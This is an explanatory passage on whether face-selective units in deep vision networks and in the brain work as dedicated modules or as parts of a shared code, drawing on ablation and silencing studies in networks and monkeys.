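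The mostly-zero and unrestricted weights predicted responses to 1,000 new images about equally well. Prince and colleagues then silenced the 1 per cent of units with the largest weights in each set and measured the loss for every ImageNet class. Across classes, the two sets of losses had a correlation of only 0.149. The most affected classes for the mostly-zero weights included trombones and balance beams, whose photographs often show people's faces, while those for the unrestricted weights included container ships and poles.

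Part of the disagreement may come from the test. The unrestricted method spreads its weights over many similar units, so the top 1 per cent of units contribute only a small part of the prediction, and some of them may have negative weights. The experiment also used one person's data and had no patient with matching damage to show which profile is closer to a human deficit. Still, it shows that predicting a region's responses well is not enough to identify which units function like that region. A study that treats certain units as "the network's fusiform face area" should therefore silence those units as well as correlate their responses with the region's.

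### Modules or parts of a shared code

*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* describes two main ways neuroscientists interpret the evidence on category-selective cortex. In the modular view, the face area is a separate mechanism for processing faces, and strong activity there directly signals a face. The best evidence for this view is selective recognition deficits, but it does not explain how people recognise chairs or bicycles, because only a few categories have such regions. In the distributed view, the brain represents every category by a pattern of activity across a large population of neurons, and low activity is as informative as high activity. The best evidence for this view is that researchers can decode faces and other objects from activity both inside and outside the face-selective regions.

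Ablation results weaken the argument from decoding. Hayne and colleagues found groups of units that carried much information about a class but could be silenced with little effect on recognition of that class, so the brain may also contain information that it does not use. The double dissociation between face and object filters supports the modular interpretation more directly, because it is hard to explain if every filter contributes a little to everything.

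Other network results fit the modular reading less well. Face-selective units appear in networks that learn without labels, and silencing them impairs recognition of dogs and seat belts. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* therefore proposes a compromise: the selective units are parts of one general code for images, but strongly active units pass most of the relevant information on to the next layer. The share of selective units and the strength of their preferences both increased with depth, as expected under this account. The units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words also predicted responses in the corresponding regions of the human brain.

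Khosla and Wehbe found further evidence for a general code. When they trained their networks without any images of a region's preferred category, the simulated voxels mostly still preferred that category. For example, a network fitted to the face area could learn a preference for faces without any faces in its training images. This suggests that the face area responds to visual patterns that are common in faces but also occur elsewhere. However, this evidence concerns how the region's responses can be modelled, and people might still need the region only for faces even if it is built from general-purpose filters.

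Afraz and colleagues face a similar choice between two explanations of their results in monkeys. In the first, later stages identify a face only if face-detecting neurons fire. In the second, each patch of cortex supports any task for which it carries usable information, whether or not the task involves faces. They prefer the second because it covers all objects. The effect of silencing a patch correlated with how well its neurons distinguished male from female faces (r = −0.60), but also with the patch's preference for faces (r = −0.57). These two properties tend to occur together in patches a millimetre wide.

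In individual recording sites, preference for faces and information about face identity are only weakly related (r = 0.25), so more precise tools could separate them. In a network, researchers can already do this by silencing units that strongly prefer faces but carry little information about whose face it is, then comparing the effect with that of silencing units with the opposite combination. If silencing the first group impairs face identification more, the network uses those units as a gate. If silencing the second group impairs it more, the network relies on whichever units carry the information, and a preference for faces is a poor guide to which ones those are.
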